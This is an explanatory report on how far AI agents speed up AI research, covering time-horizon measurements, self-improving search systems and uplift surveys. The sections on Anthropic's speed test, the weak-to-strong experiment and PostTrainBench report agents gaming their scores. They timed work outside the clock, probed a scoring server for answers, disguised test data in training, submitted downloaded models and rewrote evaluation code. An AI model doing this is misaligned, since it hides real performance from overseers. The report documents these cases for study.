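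METR has since added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, but measuring those times properly takes a lot of skilled labour. Timing one person on a 40-hour task takes a full working week, a reliable average needs several people, and some of them will fail. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to test how much errors in the human times affect the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error the size of the usual difference between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon might really be 17 hours or 92.

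That analysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, who finish sooner. This would bias the trend by making those tasks look shorter than they are and the estimated time horizons of recent models too low.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may explain part of the sudden rise from Opus 3 to Sonnet 3.7, when horizons doubled every 2.7 months, because those models crossed the range where difficulty barely rose. Over the next year,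 horizons rose from an hour and a half to 12 hours, a range where difficulty increases more evenly, and doubled every four months.

### Why a week in one test is two hours in another

OpenAI's October figures imply a rough horizon for real research tasks. If the two bands represent tasks of three and six hours, the October success rates of 46% and 35% fit METR's curve with a horizon of about 2.4 hours. The March rates give about 0.9 hours. The October horizon for delegated work is therefore about 17 times shorter than a 40-hour week, and it doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. Two points are barely enough to fit such a curve, and changes in delegation could account for some of the growth. But the gap between 2.4 and 40 hours is too large for the choice of midpoints to explain.

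Part of the gap comes from differences between the tasks. METR's original suite consists largely of work that a program can check automatically, with instructions complete enough for a stranger to follow. A researcher's request may leave out important details that a colleague would already know. Task lengths may not be comparable either, because a programmer new to a codebase spends hours learning what an OpenAI employee already knows. An insider might finish a "four-hour task" in METR's suite much faster. A researcher may also interrupt an agent after having a better idea, so a reasonable attempt can be counted as one that needed help. OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that people disagree about how to interpret this.

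The delegated-task figures are the better guide for a manager deciding what to hand over to an agent, because those tasks have the vague instructions and missing context of real work. METR's time horizons are better for comparing models over time.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI tried a third approach, asking models to do the institute's own work and grading the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why ordinary benchmarks can overstate what AI does in practice. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do instead of by what people can do. Benchmarks also favour work that is easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models to do well on them.

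The tasks are ones Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning a research project. Models have to gather context, use tools and handle the complications a staff member would face. Graders score each result against a rubric. In October, the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers six models, including two newer releases. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, but none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. They came closest when analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

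A model can score 82% on average and still never pass. If a usable report has to meet ten requirements, and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one independently, it will meet all ten only about 14% of the time. In practice, a report with sound data and the wrong headline finding may earn most of the marks and still need someone to rewrite it. Correcting the draft may take much less time than starting again, but the employee who does so has to be good enough to see what is wrong.

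The two leading models scored 17 points apart, even though they roughly tie on Epoch's capabilities index. Models that are about equally good at benchmarks can therefore be quite unequal at a particular organisation's work. Epoch doesn't build frontier models, so its results may not carry over to debugging a training run at Anthropic. They are more relevant to planning studies and analysing and explaining evidence, which researchers at AI companies also do.

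### Which research work agents do reliably

Agents are strongest at well-specified technical work that quickly produces a clear result. They troubleshoot well enough that OpenAI's researchers now ask colleagues for less help. Claude can beat skilled people at making a training program run faster when the goal and the tests are fixed in advance. Agents are also suited to monitoring training runs, because they can compare each run with what a healthy one looks like.

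An agent with a 79% success rate is very useful if an engineer is on call, but its chance of completing five such tasks in a row is only about 31%, if failures are independent. A missed fault can waste days of a large cluster's time, so a company would be unwise to leave an important run to an agent with that success rate.

Agents can also fail at tasks that have a clear test. Tests can check whether code that serves models returns the right outputs at the right speed, but agents wrote such code successfully without help only a quarter of the time. A likely reason is that the code has to fit into a large system, where a change that works by itself can slow down or break something else. A maintainer may also reject code that passes its tests.

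Agents do worst at deciding what is worth doing or what a result means. On Epoch's research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for any process in which agents choose among their own results, and a reason for caution about success rates based on one AI model's grading of another. In METR's new tests of judgement, models designed evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report criticised agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop".

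Training methods help explain the pattern. Reinforcement learning depends on scores, which are easy to supply when software can check the answer and hard to supply when the value of a research direction emerges months later. This slows progress on judgement but has not prevented it. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. One OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. It is harder to say how fast that advantage is shrinking, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

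## Letting AI search for improvements against a fixed test

If software can grade an attempt quickly, an AI system can work through a whole cycle of improvement alone. It proposes a change, runs it, scores it, keeps it if it is good enough and tries again, for days if necessary. Self-improvement is more complete here than anywhere else in AI research. The procedure is short enough to write out:

```
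archive = [starting program and its score]
repeat until the time or money runs out:
    parent = a program from the archive, usually a high-scoring one
    child  = the AI model's edited version of parent
    score  = evaluator(child)
    if child works, add it and its score to the archive
return the highest-scoring program in the archive
```

People write the evaluator before the search starts, and the model must not be able to edit it. Otherwise, the easiest way for the model to get a high score is to change the scoring.

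A model whose suggestions are mostly bad can still make progress if testing is quick. If one proposal in a hundred is an improvement, each step forward takes about 100 tests. That is under two hours if a test takes a minute, but more than three months if a test takes a day. The method therefore suits short programs and small models far better than frontier training runs.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced a system of this kind, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. The user describes the problem and supplies a starting program, which can be naive. The user typically supplies the evaluator too, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Two of Google's Gemini models write changes to the program. The faster one, Flash, covers a wide range of ideas, and the more powerful one, Pro, makes deeper suggestions. In each round, the system prompts the models with some of its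 better programs and stores the new versions they write, along with their scores.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports two savings that bear directly on AI development. One is a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. As VentureBeat explains, a machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors. The new rule uses more of this idle capacity. It recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and had been running for over a year when AlphaEvolve was announced.

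The other saving came from a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a chip, in this case multiplying large matrices. AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Amdahl's law explains why so little of the gain came through. If the kernel takes up a share *p* of training time and now runs 1.23 times faster, then

$$p\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) = 0.01$$

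so *p* is about 5%. Even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would have cut training time by only about 5%.

Gemini models had reduced the time needed to train Gemini models, so this is literally self-improvement, but it compounds very slowly. If every round of search cut training time by another 1%, it would take 69 rounds to halve it, and each round would have to find something new to speed up. The labour saved may matter more. Google DeepMind says that optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

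A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. In two days, the system had found better rules for deciding what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That gain is far bigger than Google's 1%, probably because Klarna's code had more room for improvement. Google now sells AlphaEvolve to Google Cloud customers, so it has reason to publicise only the successful searches.

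The method doesn't depend on Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source version that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve edits whatever program the user gives it, but its own search code stays the same. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the same procedure to an agent's own code. The name comes from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proof-based design for a program that rewrites itself, but Zhang and colleagues used a test instead of a proof.

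An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The first agent had a deliberately simple scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a parent from its archive of agents, favouring those that scored well and had few offspring. The parent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The system then tested the new agent on 10 coding tasks to check that it could still edit code. If it passed, it tried 50 more, and the most promising agents were tested on 200 tasks in total.

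The tasks came from SWE-bench, which gives an agent a real bug report from an open-source project and checks its repair with the project's tests. The agents' success rate rose from 20% to 50% in about two weeks. The new features included a tool for viewing selected lines instead of whole files, and a routine that tried a task several times and used a model to pick the best attempt.

Two comparison runs tested which parts of the procedure mattered. In one, the original agent wrote all the changes, so improvements to the agents could not improve the process of making them. Scores rose at first but levelled off early. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the recursion helped, although the result may be partly due to chance, because a run takes two weeks and is expensive to repeat. The other run always built on the latest agent instead of drawing on an archive, so one bad change could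 hold back everything that followed. In the main run, performance fell and recovered twice along the line of agents that led to the best one.

The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout, so the search found better ways to use it. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model to future work because training takes so much computing power.

Much of the rise also came from fixing a weak original scaffold, which was evidently limiting both models. When Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into that scaffold, it scored 19%, no better than its predecessor. In the evolved scaffold it scored 59.5%. After two weeks of search, the finished agent roughly matched the best human-designed open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced. That is impressive, but the agent was still worse than the best proprietary ones.

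Later systems have made some of the fixed parts more flexible. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is. This addresses a weakness in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which was built on the assumption that the agents best at coding would also be best at improving themselves. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change how it chose parents or kept its archive, but Hyperagents makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The 50% score is no longer near the top of SWE-bench, where the best models now come close to full marks.

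### Speeding up a small model's training code

Anthropic runs the same optimisation test on each new model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Data Science Dojo reports a figure for Mythos 5, apparently from the same test.

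| Model | Average speedup | Gain over the model above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | about 3× | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5× | 5.5× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34× | 2.1× |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 51.9× | 1.5× |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 69.6× | 1.3× |

Anthropic warns against reading this result as a 50-fold speedup in real-world training, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Without changing the calculation itself, a program that uses only 2% of a chip's capacity could be made up to 50 times faster, while one that already uses half could at most double its speed. Companies carefully tune the code for their largest training runs because every wasted hour is so expensive, so AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini is a better guide to what this kind of search adds to those runs.

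The gains in the table may be shrinking for the same reason. Each new model has less waste left to remove, so the slowdown doesn't show that the models themselves are improving more slowly.

The 4-fold speedup used for comparison is what a person achieves in a working day, not the most a person could achieve. In another of Anthropic's tests, on kernel optimisation, the company equates a 4-fold speedup with one hour of human work, 200-fold with eight hours and 300-fold with 40 hours, so a few extra hours can greatly increase the speedup. On that test Mythos Preview reached 399-fold, beyond the 40-hour mark. Opus 4.6 went from 190-fold to 427-fold when Anthropic gave it an experimental scaffold, so the code around a model can matter more than the choice of model.

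Mythos Preview also found a new way to cheat on the speed test. In some runs, it found a function that ran outside the timed part of the program and moved all the real work there, so the timer measured almost nothing. Anthropic excluded those runs, and people checked the highest-scoring runs by hand.

Mythos Preview passed the top human thresholds on all the research tasks that Anthropic had used to show that its models fell short of automating research. Yet Anthropic judged that it was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. In a survey of 18 people at Anthropic, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. Its reported weaknesses included managing vague, week-long tasks and checking its own claims. A test with a fixed goal and an automatic score requires very little of either skill.

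### Can a weak model supervise a stronger one?

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents worked on an open research question rather than an engineering task such as making code faster. The question was how a weak AI model can train a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. In the experiment, a small model played the role of the human supervisors.

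Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two open models, a teacher with half a billion weights and a student with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The teacher labelled the training examples, with many mistakes, and the student had to learn from those labels. The score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

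$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a - a_{\text{teacher}}}{a_{\text{max}} - a_{\text{teacher}}}$$

Here *a* is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and *a*~max~ is its accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means the student is 64.6% accurate, and a PGR of 0.97 means it is 79.4% accurate.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then took over. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared findings on a forum and sent predictions to a separate server that returned only the score. After five days and 800 agent-hours, they reached a PGR of 0.97 for about $18,000.

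The comparison favored the agents in several ways. At eight hours a day, the two people worked for about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the people's code. Even so, the increase from 0.23 to 0.97 is large, and an agent costs $22 an hour, much less than a researcher.

Besides choosing the problem, people contributed to the 0.97 by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas, and their PGR was a little under 0.7. More detailed instructions lowered performance. Agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents that could first test an idea in a small experiment and then decide whether to pursue it.

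This freedom gives an agent an advantage over a purely evolutionary search, which uses only the score. If a promising idea fails because one setting made training unstable, an evolutionary search may drop it, whereas an agent can read the training log, correct the setting and try again. Wen and colleagues saw this in their development runs but did not test it at full scale.

Some of the agents' ideas worked on other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse.

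The team tried one of the agents' methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. Performance rose by half a point, which is within the range of chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The method uses the student model's own leanings to estimate how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, then corrects the labels accordingly. On the production data, those leanings were too weak to be useful. This was a single attempt, and nobody has reported how the best method, which scored 0.97, does at that scale. The result is still a warning that a search on small models can find tricks that work only on those models and that data.

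The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the coding task, they ran the programs they were meant to judge and read off the answers. They tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored best, which can make a worthless change look like an improvement by chance. They also extracted answers from the scoring server by changing their prediction for one example and leaving the rest alone, so that a higher score meant the new prediction was right. With unlimited submissions, an agent could in principle recover every answer this way, although these agents did it only for the five examples they were least sure of.

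Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries, but none of the researchers had predicted the tricks. The agents never altered the evaluator. Agents can learn a test's answers from repeated scores even when they cannot edit the test, so researchers also need fresh data that the agents could not query during the search.

### Agents that train other models

The Darwin Gödel Machine left its model unchanged, and the weak-supervision agents trained models for one narrow purpose. A full cycle would require agents to do all the training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested a small version of this. An agent received a raw model, a target benchmark and 10 hours on one high-end Nvidia chip. It had to find data, choose a method, write the training code and submit a better model. The test covered four raw models and seven benchmarks,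 including mathematics, coding, health advice and function calling (using software tools through correctly written commands).

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, while the developers' own finished versions of the same models averaged 51.1%. Most of the agent's gain came from fixing the format of answers that the raw models could often already produce. Showing the raw models a few worked examples, without any training, raised the average to 18.1%.

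Agents have improved a lot since then. *TrainExplorer* (2026), from November, includes results for newer agents on one of the four raw models. The best general-purpose agent in each set of results compares with the official models as follows:

| | Raw model | Best agent | Official model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank and colleagues, March (four models) | 7.5% | 23.2% | 51.1% | 36% |
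| *TrainExplorer*, November (one model) | 4.5% | 36.5% | 44.8% | 79% |

The November agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The two rows cover different sets of models, so the rise from 36% to 79% is only a rough guide to progress.

Even an agent that closed the whole gap would not have matched the developers, because it trains a separate model for each benchmark, while the official version is a single model that has to do well on all seven and on many other tasks. This specialisation explains how agents can beat the developers on narrow targets. In the March tests, an agent running on GPT-5.1 Codex Max got one of Google's small models to 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's own version. But on creative writing, the November agent's model scored 14% and the official one 49%.

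Agents often cheated. The rules banned training on the test questions and submitting someone else's model. An AI judge inspected each run, and any run it caught received the raw model's score. The judge flagged contamination (the use of test material in training) 23 times across five agents. Twelve of those flags came from Opus 4.6's 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into its training data and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. An agent running on Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train anything useful and submitted a finished model from the internet. In an early trial, before Rank and colleagues tightened the instructions, an agent rewrote the evaluation code to inflate its scores.

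Some violations look more like forgetting than deceit. One agent noted early on that it must not use OpenAI's models to generate training data. Hours later, after a series of failures, it did so, probably because the rule was no longer in its context window.

The top-scoring agent also broke the rules most often. From this, Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The evidence is thin, because the second-place agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only 1.6 points lower and was never flagged for cheating.

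### Who chooses the score

These systems improve whatever their score measures. An agent that has to raise a function-calling score produces a model that is good at function calling, but the procedure would not reveal if the model had become worse at giving health advice. To prevent that, someone has to add health advice to the score and decide how much it counts.

Designing a good score can take most of the work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often could not state the right constraints in advance, and discovered what they had left out when early results scored well but were useless. Wen and colleagues expect a similar shift in safety research, from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can pursue without exploiting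 their flaws. They chose their own problem partly because it had a single objective score, which most safety problems lack. In production, a new method must also work with the company's chips and existing software, requirements that are hard to reduce to a number.

Researchers are now trying to make models better at running the search. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a large supply of practice tasks in which agents train other models. Developers can then use records of the agents' work to teach a model this skill. That would remove one limit of the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose model never learned from its own search. But the practice tasks also need a way to be scored, and METR found that even recent models were only borderline capable of designing tests.

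## Converting time saved into faster progress

Agents can do a large share of an AI company's work, and do some of it well, without making its models improve much faster. By Amdahl's law, an engineer who writes code ten times faster gains much less than that overall. To estimate how much faster progress becomes, one has to follow the gain through four quantities: coding speed, the output of each researcher, the company's total research labour, and the rate at which its models improve. The gain usually shrinks on the way, as in this invented example:

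| Quantity | Gain | Why it is smaller than the gain above |
|---|---|---|
| Coding speed | 10× | |
| One researcher's output | 3.2× | Coding took up only half of the researcher's time |
| The company's research labour | 2.5× | Some staff write little code |
| Rate of capability progress | 1.4× | Progress also depends on compute |

The 3.2 and the 1.4 come from two simple economic models, one of how coding combines with a researcher's other work and one of how labour combines with compute. The 2.5 is an assumption. Real estimates are uncertain at every step, starting with how much time AI saves.

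### Timing people with and without AI

Uplift is how many times more a worker produces with AI than without it, and the most direct way to measure it is a randomised trial. METR ran the best-known one between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they meant to do, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

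The slowdown result is out of date, because the models of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took 4% less. The interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the recruits, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

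METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. Another admitted withholding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

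The tasks missing from the trial are the ones AI helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI shortens six of them to nine hours each and the other four to one hour each, so the list takes 58 hours instead of 100. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial, METR will measure a saving of 10% when the true saving is 42%. For this reason METR thinks its estimates are probably too low, though it can't tell by how much. Agents also make tasks harder to time, because developers often did other work while an agent ran and then struggled to say how long the task had taken them.

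One alternative is to look at finished work and estimate how long it would have taken without AI. METR (2026) did this using records of seven of its own technical staff working with Claude Code in January 2026, and estimated that they had finished those tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster. Epoch AI had three frontier models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's changes were estimated at more than 24 hours of work. Both methods estimate the labour the work would have taken without AI, which overstates the work's value if nobody would have spent that much labour on it. METR therefore treats its speedup factors as a soft upper bound on uplift.

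A newer design avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This gain comes on top of whatever Opus 4.6 already added over working by hand. It is probably larger than the gain on most research work, because agents are at their best when speeding up a script against a timer.

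### Asking people how much AI helps them

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and managers, and asked separately about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times faster with AI. The median answers to three questions about value, such as how long they would have needed to deliver something equally valuable without AI, were lower, ranging from 1.4 to 2 times.

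An example adapted from METR shows why the figure for speed can be much higher. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI doesn't affect the rest of the work. Doing that week's work without AI would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks. By this measure the academic is 3.9 times faster, but the only extra output is a website that wasn't worth building without AI.

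Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven respondents put their gain at ten times or more on at least two of the questions. METR could check the public output of two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial, in which developers felt faster but worked more slowly. The sample is also weak, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to finish a long survey.

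Anthropic's staff report larger gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median answer was that they produced around 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude things like the academic's website. But Anthropic says many respondents may not have thought carefully about such distinctions, and expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

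METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they do now, including those they took on because AI made them quick. Consistent with this, the surveys' estimate of 4 is closer to METR's estimate of 3 for speed than to its estimates for value. Part of the difference may still be real, because Anthropic's staff had a stronger model than the public did. If the staff overestimated by as much as the developers in the 2025 trial, a factor of about 1.4, the true figure would be about 2.8, but nobody knows whether people still overestimate by that much.

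In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey the report relied on was little help in judging the level of risk, because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR now recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and direct the questions to managers or productivity researchers, who already have to decide what AI is worth to the company.

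### From eight times the code to more research

The roughly eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic doesn't depend on anyone's impression of their own speed. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that this figure alone implies that Anthropic's researchers get more than twice as much done, even if AI helps them only with code.

Kwa's argument uses a production function, a formula that relates what goes into an activity to what comes out. Let *q*~c~ be a researcher's output of code and *q*~o~ the output of everything else, such as planning and analysis, each measured relative to its level before AI. If β is the share of time that went on coding before AI, research output *Y* is

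$$Y = \left[\beta\, q_c^{\,\rho} + (1-\beta)\, q_o^{\,\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how well more code can make up for a lack of other work. At σ = 0, more of either is useless without more of the other, while at high values one can easily replace the other.

Now suppose AI makes coding *g* times faster per hour and speeds up nothing else. A researcher who divides the day so as to get the most research done will produce *M* times as much code and *U* times as much research, where

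$$M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{\beta g^{\sigma-1} + 1-\beta}, \qquad U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + 1-\beta\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

At σ = 0, the formula for *U* is Amdahl's law. At σ = 1, the exponent involves division by zero, so we take the limit, *U* = *g*^β^, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. In this case, the researcher spends the same share of time on coding as before, so *M* equals *g*.

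In this model, uplift depends heavily on σ as well as on coding speed. With β at one half, as Kwa assumes, a tenfold increase in coding speed gives an uplift of 1.8 if σ is 0, 3.2 if it is 1 and 5.5 if it is 2. But Anthropic has measured *M*, the amount of code produced, which depends on both coding speed and how much time people choose to spend coding.

Take σ = 0.5, so that extra code is of limited use without more of the other work. Writing *x* for the square root of *g* and setting *M* to 8 gives

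$$\frac{x}{0.5/x + 0.5} = 8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x^2 = 4x + 4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 4.83$$

so coding is about 23 times faster. The researcher doesn't need 23 times as much code, and cuts coding from 50% of the day to 17%, which still yields eight times the code. Other work now gets 83% of the day. The uplift is 1/(0.5/4.83 + 0.5)², or 2.75.

With σ = 2, code substitutes well for other work. The equation is the same, but its solution is now *g*, so coding is only 4.83 times faster. The researcher increases coding to 83% of the day and again produces eight times the code. The uplift is 0.5 × 4.83 + 0.5, or 2.91.

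The researcher's day looks completely different in these two cases, yet the uplift is almost the same. Kwa gives results for a wider range:

| σ | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

Values of σ close to zero don't fit the data. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, a researcher freed from all coding could at most double their other work, so they would want only twice as much code. Kwa also thinks it implausible that researchers code more than 23 times faster or spend less than 17% of their time coding, which puts σ at 0.5 or above.

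This stability is partly a coincidence, as Kwa points out. The effect of σ nearly cancels when *M* is close to *e*², or about 7.4, but not when *M* is much larger. For the 45-fold rise in code that Anthropic reported in October, the same formulas give an uplift of 3.7 if σ is 0.5 and 12 if σ is 2. So even if the 45-fold figure were comparable with the 8-fold one, the resulting estimate of uplift would be much less precise.

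The estimate depends more on β than on σ. Kwa set β to one half because that was roughly the median answer people gave when asked, and says a fuller analysis should vary it. At σ = 1, an eightfold rise in code implies an uplift of 1.9 if coding used to take 30% of researchers' time, and 4.3 if it took 70%. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers divided their time before they had agents.

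AI may also speed up important code much less than low-stakes code. Kwa tried a version that assumes this. If coding time used to be split evenly between the two, low-stakes code becomes 22.6 times faster to write and important code 2.8 times faster. The uplift falls to about 2.5, which is also Kwa's overall estimate of the effect of coding agents.

A bigger problem is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers with suitable data wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's central estimate, which he calls sketchy, is that Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times wordier. If so, the real increase in code per person is 4.4-fold instead of 8-fold, and the uplift is around 2. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent growth. AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when code per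 person was 2.5 times its old level, and that figure has since risen to 8 times.

Researchers may also produce code because it is easy or fun. The model assumes that they divide their time to produce the most research, so it treats the volume of code as evidence that the code was worth writing. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used agents to diagram all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a whole statistical method for one quick check.

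Others at METR disagree with Kwa about how much to conclude from this. Nate Rush accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible, but objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from one metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the true increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. In Kwa's simplest model, that gives an uplift of 1.6. Rush also doubts that the figure covers the right group of people. The two mostly agree about the economics, so better evidence about the code could settle much of their disagreement. To get that evidence, Anthropic could ask experienced engineers to grade a random sample of merged changes by how much they contributed to research.

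### Faster researchers or more researchers

An uplift of 2.5 could mean that AI helps as much as making every researcher work 2.5 times faster (serial uplift, which Kwa estimates) or as much as having 2.5 times as many researchers (parallel uplift).

Serial uplift, which makes each worker faster, is worth more than adding workers in parallel. If a project takes five days of thinking and each day's work depends on the previous day's conclusions, someone who thinks ten times faster finishes in half a day. Ten people at normal speed still need most of the five days, and they also have to keep one another informed. The same problem limits what a researcher gains from launching ten agents at once, unless the work divides into independent parts.

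Survey respondents may not draw this distinction. METR asked them how many copies of themselves, working without AI, a team would have to hire to replace them. It expected larger answers to this than to its question about how long the same work would take one person, because several people lose time coordinating, but the answers weren't clearly larger.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt considered the most literal reading of the Anthropic poll result, a serial uplift of 4 that covers thinking and meetings as well as coding. He thought this very unlikely and guessed that the real figure was about 1.55 across all research labour and 1.75 for research engineering alone.

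In the two guesses, a company's research labour speeds up less than its engineers do because engineers spend more of their time on work that agents do well, while other staff spend more of theirs choosing experiments and interpreting results. Greenblatt's figures are rough and well below Kwa's 2.5, even though both concern serial uplift at Anthropic in spring 2026.

### How much labour it takes to double progress

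Anthropic and Greenblatt also disagree about how much a given uplift speeds up progress. In the system card, a technical document published with Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall rate of progress would take uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". If the observed uplift is 4, as in the staff poll, progress would double at an uplift of about 40. Greenblatt estimates that it would double at about 5.

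The size of this gap matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at a doubling of progress due to AI. A company whose staff report a fourfold gain is far from that threshold if doubling progress takes a 40-fold uplift, but could reach it with one more good model if doubling takes only a fivefold uplift.

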